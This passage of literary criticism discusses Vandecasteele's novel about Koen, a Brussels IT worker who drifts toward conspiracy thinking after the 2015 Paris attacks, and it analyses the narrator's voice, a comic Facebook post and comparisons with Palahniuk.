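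For several pages Koen walks through the city with Felix while the narrator lists what Koen doesn't know. He doesn't know that the French police have fired more than five thousand shots at a flat in Saint-Denis to kill three people, or that two friends have driven from Brussels to Paris to fetch Salah Abdeslam, one of the attackers, and that the police stopped their car three times on the way back and let it go. The narrator calls the trip of more than six hundred kilometres an average favour between friends, while Koen lets a friendship lapse as soon as a visit requires a bus instead of the metro.

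The funniest of these digressions is about El Khazzani's lawyer, who claimed that her client had found his weapons in a little park near the Brussels-South station and had only meant to commit a robbery. The narrator readily believes that guns are easy to get in Brussels, but not that there is a park near the station.

Koen starts to change in the days after the Paris attacks. The narrator cites Koen's search history, which suggests that he spent hours reading about them, especially once it became clear that nearly all the attackers came from the Brussels area. Until then he had believed well-meaning politicians and activists who said such violence was a reaction to poverty, boredom or colonialism. Now he wants to know why these men were so eager to kill, and neither religion nor social class seems a good enough explanation. When Felix asks whether they are really safe, Koen sounds less and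 less convincing.

His own answer is that the killers regard destruction as a privilege. They want to turn everything into a wasteland where they will come out on top, an idea they seem to have taken from *Mad Max* films and cheap hip-hop videos. They don't want to conquer territory, since the streets are already theirs. He then describes a conspiracy in which the outbursts of aggression in the city are now parts of one enormous plan rather than separate incidents. People pass the plan on in whispers on the street corners of Molenbeek, a poor district where several of the attackers had lived. The secret services and decent citizens can't hear it, but it is clear to those who want to hear nothing else.

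The narrator is describing the plotters and their friends, but the description fits Koen at least as well, since he has been reading about little else for days and now thinks every disturbance is part of a plan.

Public debate about online radicalisation often concentrates on recruiters and on the algorithms that video sites and social networks use to recommend content. Researchers disagree about how much these recommendations push users towards extreme material and how much users look for it themselves. In these pages, Koen looks for it himself, starting with a question that many Europeans were asking that week. Nobody approaches him online or welcomes him to a forum, and no website steers him from one article to the next. His job in IT support makes no difference either, although he ought to know from it that a computer records its user's searches.

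A search history is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows what somebody typed and when, but not what he thought of the results. The narrator at first writes cautiously that the history "seemed to suggest" a change. A few lines later he describes Koen's theories about privilege and chaos in detail, still with an occasional "seemed", though no list of searches could contain them. He may be inventing a radical to fit the record, as an investigator or a journalist might, or he may just have a fictional narrator's usual access to characters' thoughts.

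The other document is a very long comic Facebook post from earlier in 2015. Koen argues that the only advantage of speaking Dutch in Brussels is that it gets rid of charity collectors with clipboards. They keep talking if he says no, but give up if he replies in Dutch, with great enthusiasm, that he would love to hear more, so he says it isn't his fault that he has given nothing to fight leprosy.

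The method fails once, when a young fundraiser switches to English and Koen is too vain to pretend that he doesn't speak it. As he haggles over the membership fee in a thick American accent, a shirtless homeless man overhears him and concludes that this white man with a bag from an electronics shop is Barack Obama and has to die, apparently in revenge for Bin Laden. The man follows him from street to street, muttering in Arabic. Koen hears clicking and feels a spark on his arm. The man is trying to set him on fire with a lighter that won't work. Koen compares this to stabbing somebody with a toothpick and is still not afraid for his life.

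Vandecasteele places the post after the passage about the conspiracy, although Koen wrote it months earlier, and this order changes how it reads. In the spring or summer, a confused man with a lighter was a good story for Koen's friends. By late November, Koen might well see the same man as part of the plan. The post is still online, where Koen, or anyone who later wants to explain him, can reread it.

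The narrator's opinion of Koen is harder to make out, because the two have the same sense of humour. The narrator also jokes that the extremists in Molenbeek probably take the "Saint" at the start of its full name as a provocation. Readers who laugh at this may find that they have been laughing along with Koen, just as they did with the narrator of the first story in *Generatie B*. If Vandecasteele intended to catch readers this way, he does it well. The weakness is that the narrator says so much about the news that Koen, supposedly the main character, does little except walk.

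Geerinck compared Vandecasteele with Gibson, Palahniuk and Ballard in his review of this novel, and called him a unique voice in Flemish fiction. Palahniuk is the best match here. Like this novel, *Fight Club* is about a lonely man with an office job who becomes involved in political violence, and both books are very funny until the reader starts to worry about who is telling the jokes. The novel is less like Gibson's work because its technology, at least at the start, consists of a search engine and a Facebook account.

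### Newspaper columns

Koen's post could appear in a newspaper with a little cutting. It has a provocative claim, a practical tip and an anecdote about the day the tip didn't work. Vandecasteele knew this form from his column in De Standaard. The rest of his journalism, including any regular work for De Morgen, is much harder to date than his books.

There is no known column, interview or talk up to 2026 in which Vandecasteele speaks in his own name about AI, ChatGPT, algorithms or technology companies. He may still have done so, since columnists write many short pieces that nobody collects or quotes.
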